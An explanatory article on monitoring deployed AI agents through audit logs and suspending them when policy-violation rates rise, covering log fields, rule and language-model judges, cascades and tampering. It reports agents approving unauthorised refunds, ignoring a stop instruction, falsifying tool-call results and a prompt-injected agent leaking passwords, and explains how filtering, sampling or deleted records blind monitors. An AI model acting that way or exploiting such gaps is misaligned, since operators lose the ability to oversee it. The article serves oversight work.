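# Suspending an AI System for Policy Violations Found in Its Logs

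## What does it mean to suspend an AI system for its violation rate?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one after another and carries them out by calling tools, which are software functions that look up an order, send an email or pay out money. Operators commonly log these actions. Suspending an AI system for its violation rate means checking each logged action against the operator's policy and having software stop the agent from acting when too large a share of its recent actions are judged to have broken that policy. The suspension lasts until a stated condition is met, usually that a person has found out what went wrong.

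Testing an AI system before release cannot replace measuring its violations in use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent may take different steps each time it runs the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Written instructions to the model make violations rarer but cannot rule them out. Agents also change after release. In January 2024 the parcel firm DPD updated its support chatbot, which then swore at a customer and criticised the company, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, and it disabled the AI part at once.

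A violation rate can reveal faults that customers are unlikely to report. Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to a second-hand account on the Korean news site Digital Today. Customers who gain from such a fault have little reason to complain, so it is harder to notice than the swearing of DPD's chatbot, which the company noticed without statistics.

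### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests and has set two rules. The following illustrative figures describe the agent and the component that judges it.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Judged actions | 200 an hour |
| Hard limit | $200 a refund |
| Semantic policy | Refunds only for reasons the returns policy covers |
| Violation rate of the healthy agent | 0.5% |
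| Violation rate after a faulty update | 10% |
| Share of violations that the judge flags | 80% |
| Share of compliant actions that the judge flags by mistake | 1% |

The loop begins when the agent acts, for example by approving a $60 refund for a customer who writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Software around the agent records the action as an event in the audit telemetry, the time-stamped record of the agent's actions with their inputs and context. A judge, which may be a set of rules, a second model or a person, compares the event with the returns policy. The policy covers damaged goods, so the action passes. Next the agent refunds a customer who changed her mind after four months. The policy does not cover that, so the judge raises a flag, which is its verdict that the action broke policy.

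A counter tracks the number of flags over a rolling window, such as the last hundred actions or the last half hour. The flag rate is the number of flags divided by the number of judged actions. When the rate reaches a threshold, the software cuts the agent off from the payment tool and sends waiting customers to staff. Someone then reads the flagged events, traces them to the faulty update, repairs it and restores the agent.

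Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a loop of this kind around five agents that process shop orders. Each event records a time stamp, the sending and receiving agents, the operation, its context and attributes such as the sensitivity of the data. A policy assigns each event one of four verdicts (allow, flag, quarantine or deny) with a confidence score. The system records every verdict other than "allow" for each agent within a window. As these verdicts accumulate, the response escalates from alerts to quarantine, which cancels the agent's access to tools. A sudden burst of violations triggers quarantine directly, and only an operator's manual review can then reset the mechanism.

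In their test, Pathak and Jain deliberately made 5% of operations violate policy. Their system stopped 98.3% of those violations before the operation finished, while a dashboard that displayed telemetry without automatic enforcement scored 27.1%. The comparison favours their design somewhat, since the rival systems ran without its data on how information passed from agent to agent. The test also used violations that written rules can express, such as customer data leaving its permitted region, so it gives little evidence about judging whether a customer's reason for a refund was a good one. Unlike a violation-rate monitor, the design counts violations without dividing them by the number of actions, so a busy agent moves towards quarantine faster than a quiet one with the same violation rate.

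### Hard limits and semantic policies

The shop's $200 refund maximum is a hard limit, a rule that software can check exactly from an action's fields. The software refuses any refund over $200 before money moves, regardless of the flag rate. *RATION* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access to tools, enforces explicit constraints the same way. Its monitor intercepts each proposed call, blocks it if it is forbidden, and tells the agent which rule it broke. When a call crosses a softer threshold on behaviour, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. The monitor then raises the threshold by half so that the same level of activity does not cause repeated interruptions.

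Blocking works only where the software can hold an action back. Ferrando (2026) distinguishes events that only report activity from events that hold an operation until a verdict arrives (*One Monitor Does Not Fit All*). A later verdict can support a response but cannot prevent the operation. Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If an agent proposes a $900 refund and is blocked, the attempt has cost the shop nothing, but it still belongs in the audit history, and a shop could reasonably treat a run of such attempts as a sign of trouble.

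"Refund only for a reason the returns policy covers" is a semantic policy because applying it depends on meaning or context. The refund call may contain an order number, an amount and the word "damaged", but the judge needs the conversation, the wording of the returns policy and perhaps a photograph to decide whether the kettle was damaged and whether this sort of damage counts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes a rubric for such cases. The judge picks out the tool calls that changed something outside the conversation, such as a refund or a cancellation, and uses the policies and the tools' outputs to decide whether the agent's choice complied or was a clear violation.

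Sometimes an agent cannot see the facts that determine whether its action violates policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files, including a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had put there temporarily and that only HR and management may see. Nothing in the document's title or the tool's response reveals this. Across 60 risky cases of this general kind, five models each carried out the violating action in 54 to 59. Wu and Gong built the cases to hide the deciding facts, so these figures don't estimate how often agents break policy in ordinary work. They do show that an action can look entirely proper to any model or judge that sees only what the agent saw.

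In other cases the violation lies in the trajectory, the whole sequence of events in one task or session. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read, harmless in itself, followed by an email to an outsider. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. Checking single purchases more accurately would not catch this, because the violation depends on the total.

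Software can still enforce the daily total by keeping a running sum and refusing the third purchase before it happens. *RATION* checks each proposed call against accumulated quantities. So a rule that spans many actions can still be a hard limit. A policy is semantic when no exact calculation on the recorded fields can settle whether it was violated, and the operator then relies on judges. Their verdicts may come too late to stop the refund in question, but a suspension protects the shop against the refunds that would have followed.

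### Why a rate and not a single flag

The simplest rule, suspending the agent at the first flag, is useless for the refund agent because it would shut down a healthy agent about every twenty minutes. In an average healthy hour, the agent commits one violation and the judge wrongly flags about two of its 199 compliant actions, so most flags on a healthy agent are mistakes.

After the faulty update, the agent commits about 20 violations an hour. The judge flags 16 of them and mistakenly flags about two compliant actions. It still misses one violation in five, but the number of flags per hour rises from roughly three to roughly eighteen. A rate works even though any particular verdict may be wrong, as long as the judge is more likely to flag a violation than a compliant action and enough actions accumulate for the difference to show.

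Careful human labelling also produces errors. When Wu and Gong reviewed all 600 records of what their models had done, they changed 32 labels, or 5.3%. The original labels described each test case as designed, while the review looked at what the model did in it. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from labelling the situation instead of the model's conduct, a mistake an automated judge can also make.

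The shop would also have reason to use a rate even if the judge's verdicts were perfect. The healthy refund agent breaks policy about once an hour, and the shop has decided to accept that, as it presumably accepts occasional lapses by its human staff. If the agent issues one wrongful refund, the shop should correct that refund. A raised violation rate, however, is evidence that something in or around the agent has changed, which justifies distrusting actions that nobody has examined yet.

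Companies do suspend agents over single events. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap took its agent offline after one false statement to a customer. A typo in an email had led the customer to believe that the price of a subscription would more than double, and the agent confirmed it. The error was plain once people looked, so it mattered little that a single flag is weak evidence, and an agent that misreads a price for one customer may well do so for the next. Suspending an agent over one event makes sense when the event is both certain and serious. If the shop did this for every doubtful $60 refund, it would have no agent for much of the day.

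### Errors about actions and errors about the agent

The judge can make two kinds of error about a single action. A false positive is a flag on a compliant action, such as a refund for a kettle that really was cracked. A false negative is a violation that the judge doesn't flag. Under the assumed figures, the judge flags 1% of compliant actions and misses 20% of violations, or about four violations an hour after the faulty update.

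A false suspension occurs when the monitor suspends an agent whose violation rate, the share of its actions that really break policy, has not risen above the accepted level, here 0.5%. A few false positives that fall close together by chance can cause one, and so can a change in the judge. If the shop replaces its judge with a stricter one that wrongly flags 5% of compliant actions, the flag rate jumps even though the agent's behavior has not changed. The operator sees only the share of actions that the judge flags, and cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is breaking policy more often.

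Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of the problem and the alarm. If the faulty update goes live at 10:00 and the alarm comes at 10:30, the delay is half an hour, or 100 actions, and the agent has made about ten wrongful refunds in that time. Detection delay is different from how fast the software processes each event. Pathak and Jain report a median detection latency of 8.4 milliseconds, measured from the end of one operation to the signal that it violated policy. A refund monitor could be as fast on every event and still take half an hour to raise the alarm, because it has to wait for flags to accumulate.

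With the same window, raising the threshold makes false suspensions rarer but delays warranted ones, so reducing one error increases the other. Even a warranted suspension does some harm, because it stops good actions along with bad ones. After the faulty update, nine in ten of the agent's actions still comply with policy, and a suspension makes the customers they serve wait for staff too.

### Where the design comes from

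Suspending an AI system for its violation rate draws on three older practices. The first is intrusion detection, the search for break-ins and misuse in computer systems. Denning (1987) proposed that abnormal patterns in a system's audit records can reveal security violations, and described normal behaviour with statistical profiles. The second is runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a running program against a specification and returns verdicts as events arrive. Pathak and Jain note that its established methods assume deterministic programs with well-defined states, unlike agents built on language models. The third is the software circuit breaker, which the suspension resembles. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes a wrapper that counts failed calls to another system and refuses all further calls once the count passes a threshold. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*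 counts failures within an interval, so that occasional ones do not trip the breaker. The failures in Fowler's example are timeouts, which are unambiguous, whereas the refund monitor counts opinions about what a returns policy means, some of which are wrong.

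## What must the log record before a violation can be seen?

The refund monitor counts flags, and the judge can raise a flag only on evidence in the audit telemetry. An entry reading "refund issued, $60" shows that the agent acted, but not whether the refund broke policy. For the judge to determine that, the entry must also record who acted and for whom, which tool the agent called and with what arguments, what data it relied on, what authorised the action, which version of the policy applied, and what the result was.

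Suppose the shop's returns policy covers a change of mind for 30 days after delivery, and later only if a named employee has approved an exception. The agent logs this refund:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 UTC |
| Who acted | Refund agent, session 5521 |
| For whom | Customer on order 8841 |
| Tool and arguments | Issue refund; order 8841; $60 |
| Data relied on | Delivered 41 days ago; customer wrote "changed my mind" |
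| Authorisation | (empty) |
| Policy version | Returns policy, version 7 |
| Result | $60 paid |

The refund came 11 days late, so whether it violated the policy depends on whether an employee approved it. The empty approval field could mean that no employee did, or that one approved it by chat and the approval never reached the log. The shop can't tell from this record whether the refund violated the policy. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditor can establish a violation that consists of something missing, such as a permission, only from a record that is complete for the period. The shop would have to know that every approval reaches the log before it could treat an empty field as a violation.

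Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, includes most of these fields but requires few of them. Its fuller schema requires every entry to have an identifier, a time, an event type, the agent's identity and the action. The approver, the policy version and the result are optional, and a missing result defaults to "success". A log can therefore comply with the draft and still lack the information needed to tell whether the 30-day rule was broken.

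If a record omits who took an action, an agent can appear to have violated a policy when it hasn't. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests ledgers, which are condensed versions of a log that save later checkers from rereading all of it. In one set of simulated customer-service tasks, the customer also uses tools, and the ledgers often did not record who took those actions. This omission caused most of the ledgers' false positives on one policy. A model reading the raw log flagged none of the same trajectories.

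The log should also record the source of each instruction. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that reads a bug report containing hidden instructions, then leaks passwords and deletes the project's history. Its log shows a series of ordinary-looking tool calls. A refund agent reads messages from strangers all day, so its log should show which text led to which refund.

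### Comply, violate or undecidable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy π as a function that takes a log L and returns comply, violate or undecidable. Each policy has a set of required fields. If any one of those fields is missing from every event relevant to the policy, π(L) is undecidable, however many other events the log holds.

Their structural policy decidability rate is the share of policies that the log can settle:

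decidability rate = (policies that return comply or violate) ÷ (all policies)

If the shop has ten rules and two of them need the missing approval field, the rate is 0.8. This is a coarse measure for a monitor that counts events, because a rule that counts as undecidable may still be easy to apply to most refunds. For example, a change-of-mind refund ten days after delivery complies whether or not the log has an approval field. The shop would do better to track the share of events that the judge can decide.

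The paper also defines audit detection latency, the time from the earliest action that violates a policy to the earliest moment at which the log could establish the violation. If employees' approvals reach the log in a nightly batch, the violation at 14:02 becomes decidable around midnight. The latency is then ten hours, during which the agent takes about 2,000 more actions. Waiting for enough flags to accumulate adds further delay. The measure is undefined for undetected violations, so a log can score well even if it lacks the evidence needed to detect the worst ones.

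Nian and colleagues report no measured value for either quantity. Their runtime evidence comes from their own tool, which checks calls before they run. It wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which shows that detailed logging need not slow an agent much. The formal framework covers only structural policies, which software can check from fields, and the paper lists semantic policies as an open problem. The argument about missing evidence still applies to semantic policies, because a judge that interprets meaning also needs recorded evidence.

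A rate monitor distorts the flag rate if it counts undecidable events as either compliant or flagged. If half of the violations after the faulty update are undecidable and the shop counts those as compliant, total flags fall from about eighteen an hour to about ten. If it counts every undecidable event as a flag, ten late refunds an hour with an empty approval field would raise a healthy agent's rate from three flags an hour to thirteen. It seems safer to count undecidable events separately and to treat a rise in their number as itself a fault.

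### What richer logging changed in one experiment

*CatchBench* (2026) points out that a low detection score can come from a thin log or a weak method, and that the score alone doesn't show which. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) compared two levels of logging. In its scheme, a company deposits money to back a promise that its agent will follow certain rules. Software records the agent's tool calls, and a verifier checks the record and pays the user if the agent broke a rule. The checks are fixed programs that read recorded fields, so the results don't depend on a judge's skill at reading conversation.

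The experiments used three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker tries to trick agents into serving him, for example by sending him money, and each successful attack counts as a violation. In τ³-bench, airline and retail agents serve simulated customers under a written policy, so it is the closest of the three to the refund agent. ClawsBench sets 60 office tasks. Two small models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran the first two benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 ran the third. The table combines the results of the two small models.

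| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, original logging | Detected, richer logging | False alarms, original | False alarms, richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | no change made | 16 of 194 | no change made |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

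The overall true positive rate of 63.6% is due mostly to AgentDojo, where a list of permitted recipients and destinations exposes most attacks. On the customer-service tasks, the original logs revealed fewer than one in five violating runs. Customers gave or withheld consent in conversation, and no log field recorded it.

For the richer version of the log, Hua and colleagues gave the customer-service agents a tool for requesting approval, which stored the customer's consent to the exact call. Checks of this record caught violations in 136 runs, and checks of the recorded reason for a cancellation caught them in 14. All 115 additional detections came from τ³-bench. Better recording may not explain all of them, because the agents also had a new tool and three sentences of their policy had changed to explain it. In 81 of the runs that the checks still missed, the violation depended on whether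 the agent got its facts from the customer or the tools, or made them up. Determining that would require some interpretation of the text, even if the log had more fields.

On ClawsBench, the richer log recorded what every service call returned and which account made it. This produced no new detections. It added two false alarms, for a total of 5 in the 51 runs labelled clean, because the programs could apply badly worded rules more often. Three of the five agents had exceeded a cap of three identical requests, a rule meant for agents stuck in a loop. One had shared a file without opening it, although the user had named the file. The fifth had checked two chat channels before archiving them, but with a different call from the one the program checked for. Across all three benchmarks, 15 of the 22 false alarms occurred because the user had authorised a recipient only in free text. For example,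 one user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address.

The labels are uncertain. Three language models voted on each τ³-bench and ClawsBench run, and two people checked a sample of 30 runs from each benchmark. The vote matched the people's verdict on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. On ClawsBench, the people found five violations, one of which the models had also found. The people also agreed with the program on one of the five supposed false alarms. The figures describe whole runs, so they cannot replace the shop's assumed 80% and 1%, which describe single actions.

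### Watching an action and holding it

These checks ran after the agents had finished. A record can help to stop an action only if the software writes it before the action runs and holds the action until there is a verdict. Ferrando calls this a decision event, as distinct from an observation event, which only reports the action. The same refund call can produce either, depending on how the operator has set up the software around the agent, so a log entry marked "before refund" does not prove that the software waited for a verdict.

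The shop needs decision events to enforce its $200 limit. Observation events are enough for counting flags, but a suspension still needs a point where software can hold the next call. The shop must also decide what happens when a check returns no result. Letting the refund through avoids delaying customers but leaves a gap in enforcement, while blocking it stops refunds whenever the checker fails.

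### What filtering and sampling remove

Monitors often receive a filtered view of the log. Ferrando requires that any two histories that look identical after filtering have the same verdict under the policy. Otherwise, no monitor using that view can be right about both.

In a small constructed test, an agent needed approval for each incident before it could send a report on it. With full records, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. After Ferrando erased the field linking each approval to its incident, one unsafe report went out using another incident's approval. When the monitors saw only the reporting tool's events and none of the approvals, they blocked both safe requests. In the shop's log, the order number similarly links each approval to its order.

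Filtering also changes the effect of any rule that counts events. Another of Ferrando's rules required an approval within the last six recorded steps, and dropping routine steps from the record makes an old approval look recent. The refund monitor's rolling window has the same weakness. If the shop keeps a random quarter of its events to save storage, the last hundred recorded events cover two hours instead of half an hour. If the window is fixed at half an hour instead, it holds 25 events, and a faulty agent would show about two flags in it, down from nine. A threshold of six flags, which was sensible before the change, would then rarely be reached.

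Random sampling is more likely to miss violations that span several events. If the evidence lies in three purchases and the log keeps each event with a probability of one in four, the probability that it keeps all three is only one in 64. Sampling whole sessions keeps the purchases together if they belong to one session.

Summaries lose evidence as well. *Write Once, Check Many* compared summaries, called ledgers, with raw logs on 159 trajectories of agents operating computers. A checker reading the raw log scored an AUC of 0.896, against 0.743 and 0.770 for two kinds of ledger. AUC is roughly the chance that a checker ranks a violating trajectory above a compliant one, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding back the actions that had changed something raised the first ledger's score to 0.855. Much of the lost evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which are the bulkiest part of the log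 and so the most tempting to cut.

A log can lose events without anyone choosing to omit them. Microsoft requires a full event queue to discard its oldest entries rather than make the agent wait. With the default limit of 1,024 and one event per action, the shop would begin to lose events about five hours after its log storage failed. The draft requires a count of discarded events, and the monitor should check that count before treating a quiet period as free of violations.

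### Tampering, and the event that nobody logged

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering the record of an old refund breaks the links that follow. A digital signature also lets an outsider check the log without relying on the operator's own system. Nian and colleagues note that signing a log later does not show that it was intact before the signature.

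The hash protects only the fields it covers. In version 1.0 of Microsoft's draft, it leaves out the approver, the policy version and the fingerprint of the action's arguments, so someone could insert a false approval into the late refund's entry and the chain would still verify. Microsoft plans to close this gap in the next version. An operator who controls the entire log can also hide a change by recomputing every hash, unless someone else holds a copy of an earlier one.

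Even an intact chain also cannot show an event that never entered it. Hua and colleagues had an agent write a file outside its permitted area and had the provider delete the record before fixing the log's final hash. The verifier found no violation. It did find one when the user held a signed checkpoint, a receipt covering the log up to that point, because the shortened log no longer matched. Their software also signs a notice of each call before it runs and makes the call wait until the user's program has stored the notice. The agent therefore cannot act without a record, which reverses Microsoft's priority. For one agent system, signed checkpoints added 49 milliseconds to a tool call that took 3.8 seconds on average.

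Even this covers only calls that pass through the recording software. If the refund agent can run arbitrary commands, the log may contain the command but not its effects. Agents may also falsify what gets recorded. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the software platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. A hash chain would preserve these false results, because it only protects entries after they are logged.

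Numbering the events exposes gaps in the sequence, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes linked identifiers that would let an auditor see which records are missing. Pathak and Jain's system has a detector for omitted telemetry. But a payment made by a route that the software does not watch gets no number or identifier. To find it, the shop needs a record that the agent's software did not write, such as the payment company's list of payouts. Every refund on that list should have a matching event in the log.

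### The privacy cost

The fields needed to judge a refund include the customer's name, her messages and perhaps a photograph of her kitchen. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep, and they offer no tested way to reconcile the two. Microsoft recommends support for encrypting sensitive fields and sets a default retention period of 90 days, after which the system deletes the content but keeps the hashes. Reviewers can still use the hashes to verify the chain, but nobody can judge the refund again if the customer disputes it in the fourth month.

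The shop could store less by recording a label such as "damaged" in place of the customer's words. Ferrando tested the risk of this with a report that contained a secret but was labelled as containing none. A monitor that saw only the label let the report through, while one that read the text stopped it. If the refund agent writes the label, a judge who sees nothing else will approve every refund the agent has mislabelled.

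## How is a logged action judged against the meaning of a policy?

Even a complete log entry for a $60 refund doesn't show whether the refund followed the policy. To decide that, the operator can compare the entry with the policy using logical rules, a language model, or a cascade that starts with checks that need few resources and sends the hard cases to checks that need more. Logical rules give the same answer every time, but they work only if someone has already stated the policy exactly. A language model can interpret a customer's complaint about a kettle, but it will sometimes misread it.

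### Rules over a whole trace

Suppose the shop requires its agent to verify an order, by checking that it exists and belongs to the customer, before refunding it. This is a temporal rule, meaning a rule about the sequence in which events happen. In logical form:

refund(x) ⇒ verify(x) at some earlier point

Here x stands for an order number. It must be the same number on both sides, because verifying order 8841 does not justify a refund on order 8850.

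*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks such rules against an agent's log. Software first rewrites every tool call as an event in a standard form that records the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of its output. A language model then translates the written policy into formal statements. It may use only the actions, argument names and values that occur in the log, and the system reports any clause it cannot express that way as unsupported. Finally, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks the facts of the run against one statement's requirement. If they contradict each other, the run broke the rule.

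| Event | Action | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | 8841 |
| 2 | Refund | 8841 |
| 3 | Refund | 8850 |

For event 3, the rule requires event 1 or event 2 to be a verification of order 8850. Event 1 verified a different order and event 2 was a refund, so the requirement contradicts the facts. The solver also returns a minimal set of conditions that produces the contradiction, which in this case points to event 3. A reviewer can then see which refund to examine, and the shop's counter can record a single flag against that event even though the rule involves several events.

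VIGIL treats anything missing from the log as something that did not happen, so it would flag a compliant refund if nobody had logged the verification.

The rule language can also forbid an action outright or require a later one, such as a confirmation email after every refund. The email could be sent at any point before the session ends, so VIGIL waits until then to check requirements of this kind. By that time it can only flag a violation, whereas it can block a refund if a required earlier step is missing.

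Li and colleagues tested the system on 152 runs of agents doing office, operational and engineering tasks. They labelled 72 runs as violating a written policy and 80 as benign. In the table, recall is the share of violating runs that a judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged runs that violated a policy. AgentSpec and Progent are earlier systems that decide on one pending call at a time.

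| Judge | Violating runs flagged (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Language model reading the whole run | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |

The way Li and colleagues selected runs favours a system that reads traces. They kept a violating run only if they could identify both the broken obligation and the responsible events in the record, and they discarded sampled runs whose specification was ambiguous or whose trace lacked the necessary evidence. The 95.8% is therefore recall on clear violations of checkable rules, and the shop should expect lower recall on its own log.

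The precision figure also depends on how common violations are, and here they made up almost half of the runs. If only one session in 200 broke policy, a judge with VIGIL's error rates reviewing 10,000 sessions would correctly flag 48 of the 50 violating sessions and wrongly flag 995 compliant ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

A rate monitor can work with a judge like that, but less well. If the refund judge had these error rates on single actions, the faulty update would raise flags from about 21 an hour to about 37. Under the shop's assumed figures, flags rise from three an hour to eighteen. The assumed judge catches fewer violations, but its much lower false-positive rate makes the change easier to see.

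### Where the meaning gets lost

The errors that Li and colleagues analyse in VIGIL arose outside its solver. In one false negative, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between these two steps, but both happened inside the script and never appeared as events. In one false positive, the policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model dropped the word "bulk" when translating the policy, so the system flagged an agent for moving one appointment.

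The second error is especially troublesome for a violation-rate monitor because it repeats, so averaging over more actions would not help. If the model translated "refunds after 30 days need approval" as "refunds need approval", the judge would flag every ordinary refund, and a healthy agent would look worse than the faulty one. To catch this, a person would have to read the translated rule, which is at least possible because the rule is short and written down.

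Li and colleagues also ran the system on 216 executions of published skill bundles, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that vendors supply to agents. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations, a precision of 77%. They report no labels for the runs without alerts, so recall cannot be calculated. In one run, Databricks' instructions told the agent to stop if its command-line software was missing or outdated. The version check did not return the required result, but the agent issued deployment commands anyway. Nothing was deployed, because the researchers had replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged the calls.

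In other runs, the written policy was at fault. NVIDIA's instructions for one workflow set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The agent had not disobeyed its instructions, but they should have included a limit on retries.

Checking a run took 4.38 seconds on average. The translation took 92.5% of that time, and the solver took 0.27 seconds. A shop that translated its policy once and reused the result could therefore check refunds almost immediately.

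"Verify before refunding" becomes a hard limit once it is translated into a formula, but "refund only for a reason the returns policy covers" translates less well. A formula can check whether the log contains a reason code from the permitted list, but not whether the customer's story supports that code.

### Language models as judges

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose formal rules can call a language model. FORGE uses Datalog, a language in which a conclusion such as "deny this action" follows when every listed condition holds. One possible condition, `llm_check`, passes a question and a piece of text to a language model and treats the answer as true or false.

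A demonstration of FORGE uses a personal assistant divided into four agents, each serving a different set of relationships in the life of its owner, Alex. The manager's agent asks the personal agent whether Alex is free this week. The draft reply mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. Exact conditions identify the asking and answering agents, and `llm_check` determines whether the text gives reasons for his absence instead of only times. It does, so FORGE blocks the reply. The second draft lists only when he is busy and when he is free, and it passes.

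The shop could build its returns rule the same way:

- the action is a refund;
- no employee has approved an exception for the order;
- a model answers yes to "Is the customer's reason outside the returns policy?"

If all three conditions hold, the judge raises a flag. Software checks the first two from the log, so the model can err only on the third, for which it must read the conversation and the relevant policy clause as well as the refund call.

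A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software commonly picks among them at random, so the model may pass a refund on one reading and flag the same refund on the next. An operator can reduce this variation with fixed settings, but a repeatable verdict may still be wrong, and a small change in the customer's wording may reverse it. Customers can also word their messages to influence the judge. Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of enforcement "inherently probabilistic" and leave its error rates under attack as an open problem. Their demonstration includes no error rate for ordinary use either.

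FORGE also discards the model's uncertainty by reducing its answer to true or false. A refund that is almost certainly wrongful counts as one flag, and so does a refund that is only slightly more likely than not to be wrongful. A monitor could add up the probabilities instead, so that ten refunds, each with a 50% chance of being a violation, would count as five violations. This works only if about half of such refunds really are violations, which the shop would have to check against cases that people had labelled.

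The best available comparison of a model judge with formal rules comes from the VIGIL experiment. The model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, received the full trace and the specification and returned a yes-or-no verdict with a short reason. It missed 24 of the 72 violating runs in a set where catching a violation often depended on noticing that an earlier step was missing. On AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the violation, it caught 297 violating runs and VIGIL caught 298. The experiment tested only one model with one set of instructions, so a better prompt or a newer model may narrow the gap on the harder runs. Still, the results suggest using software to check rules about sequence and the model to judge the customer's reasons.

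### Cascades

Having a large model read everything is slow and expensive. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a cascade built for personal assistants that keep memories between sessions and act through tools. TokenWall examines text just before it enters the assistant's memory, changes who the assistant acts for, or reaches a tool or an outsider.

1. **Exact checks.** Software searches the text and its metadata for patterns such as passwords, outside addresses and hidden instructions. Two of the 13 rules can block at once: one covers access to private network addresses, and the other covers destructive or irreversible actions without authorisation, including refunds. The other 11 only add evidence for the next stage.
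2. **A small auditor.** Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run locally, receives the text, its source and destination, a summary of what the owner wants, and any evidence from the exact checks. It chooses to allow the text, rewrite it, refer it to a person or block it. It also scores the risk, its own uncertainty and other qualities from 0 to 1.
3. **A larger arbiter.** The software sends unclear or high-impact cases to Qwen3.6-Plus, whose decision is final. To allow a text without this review, the small auditor must generally score its risk at no more than 0.20 and its uncertainty at no more than 0.25.

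For the refund agent, the exact checks could confirm that the order exists and that the amount is within $200. The small auditor could pass a refund based on a clear complaint about a cracked kettle, and the arbiter could judge one based on a claim that the colour looked different in the photograph.

Wang and colleagues ran the cascade on 88 attacks and 38 benign cases. Eleven of the attacks (12.5%) still worked, compared with 13 (14.7%) for the best rival. A difference of two attacks is weak evidence that TokenWall is safer, but TokenWall was also much faster, taking 16.9 seconds per attack case compared with 64.3. It called the arbiter in 15.9% of the attack cases. All but one of the benign cases (97.4%) went through, with an average delay of 0.69 seconds. A sample this small is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 14%.

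For these figures, another language model, GPT-5.5, decided whether each attack could still do harm after TokenWall had acted. A referral to a person counted as containing the attack, and TokenWall referred a third of them. The figures therefore do not measure recall and precision. A shop that adopted the design would need staff to answer these referrals, and the result would depend partly on their judgement.

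Wang and colleagues also tested the cascade with parts removed. Without the small auditor, 94.3% of attack cases went to the arbiter and the time per case rose to 74.7 seconds, with no gain in safety. Without the arbiter, the share of successful attacks rose to 20.4%. When the small auditor returned a decision without scores, that share rose to 28.4%, because the software no longer had the information it used to choose cases for review.

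The small auditor's uncertainty score is only a rough guide to which of its decisions are safe. In a replay of the 73 cases that reached it, the small auditor alone would have stopped all ten attacks with uncertainty below 0.2. It would have let through 16 of 21 between 0.2 and 0.4, and 28 of 41 between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.2, higher uncertainty did not reliably indicate greater danger. The replay also implies that the small auditor alone fails 62% of the time, about three times the 20.4% rate in the test without the arbiter, and the paper does not explain the gap.

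Any cascade misses the errors that its early stages make with high confidence, because those cases never reach the later stages. The shop can look for such errors by sending the arbiter a random sample of the refunds that the small auditor has passed.

### Judging the path instead of the step

The unit these judges assess determines which violations they can find. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes next and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Under this definition, a list of permitted tools is a special case that ignores the path.

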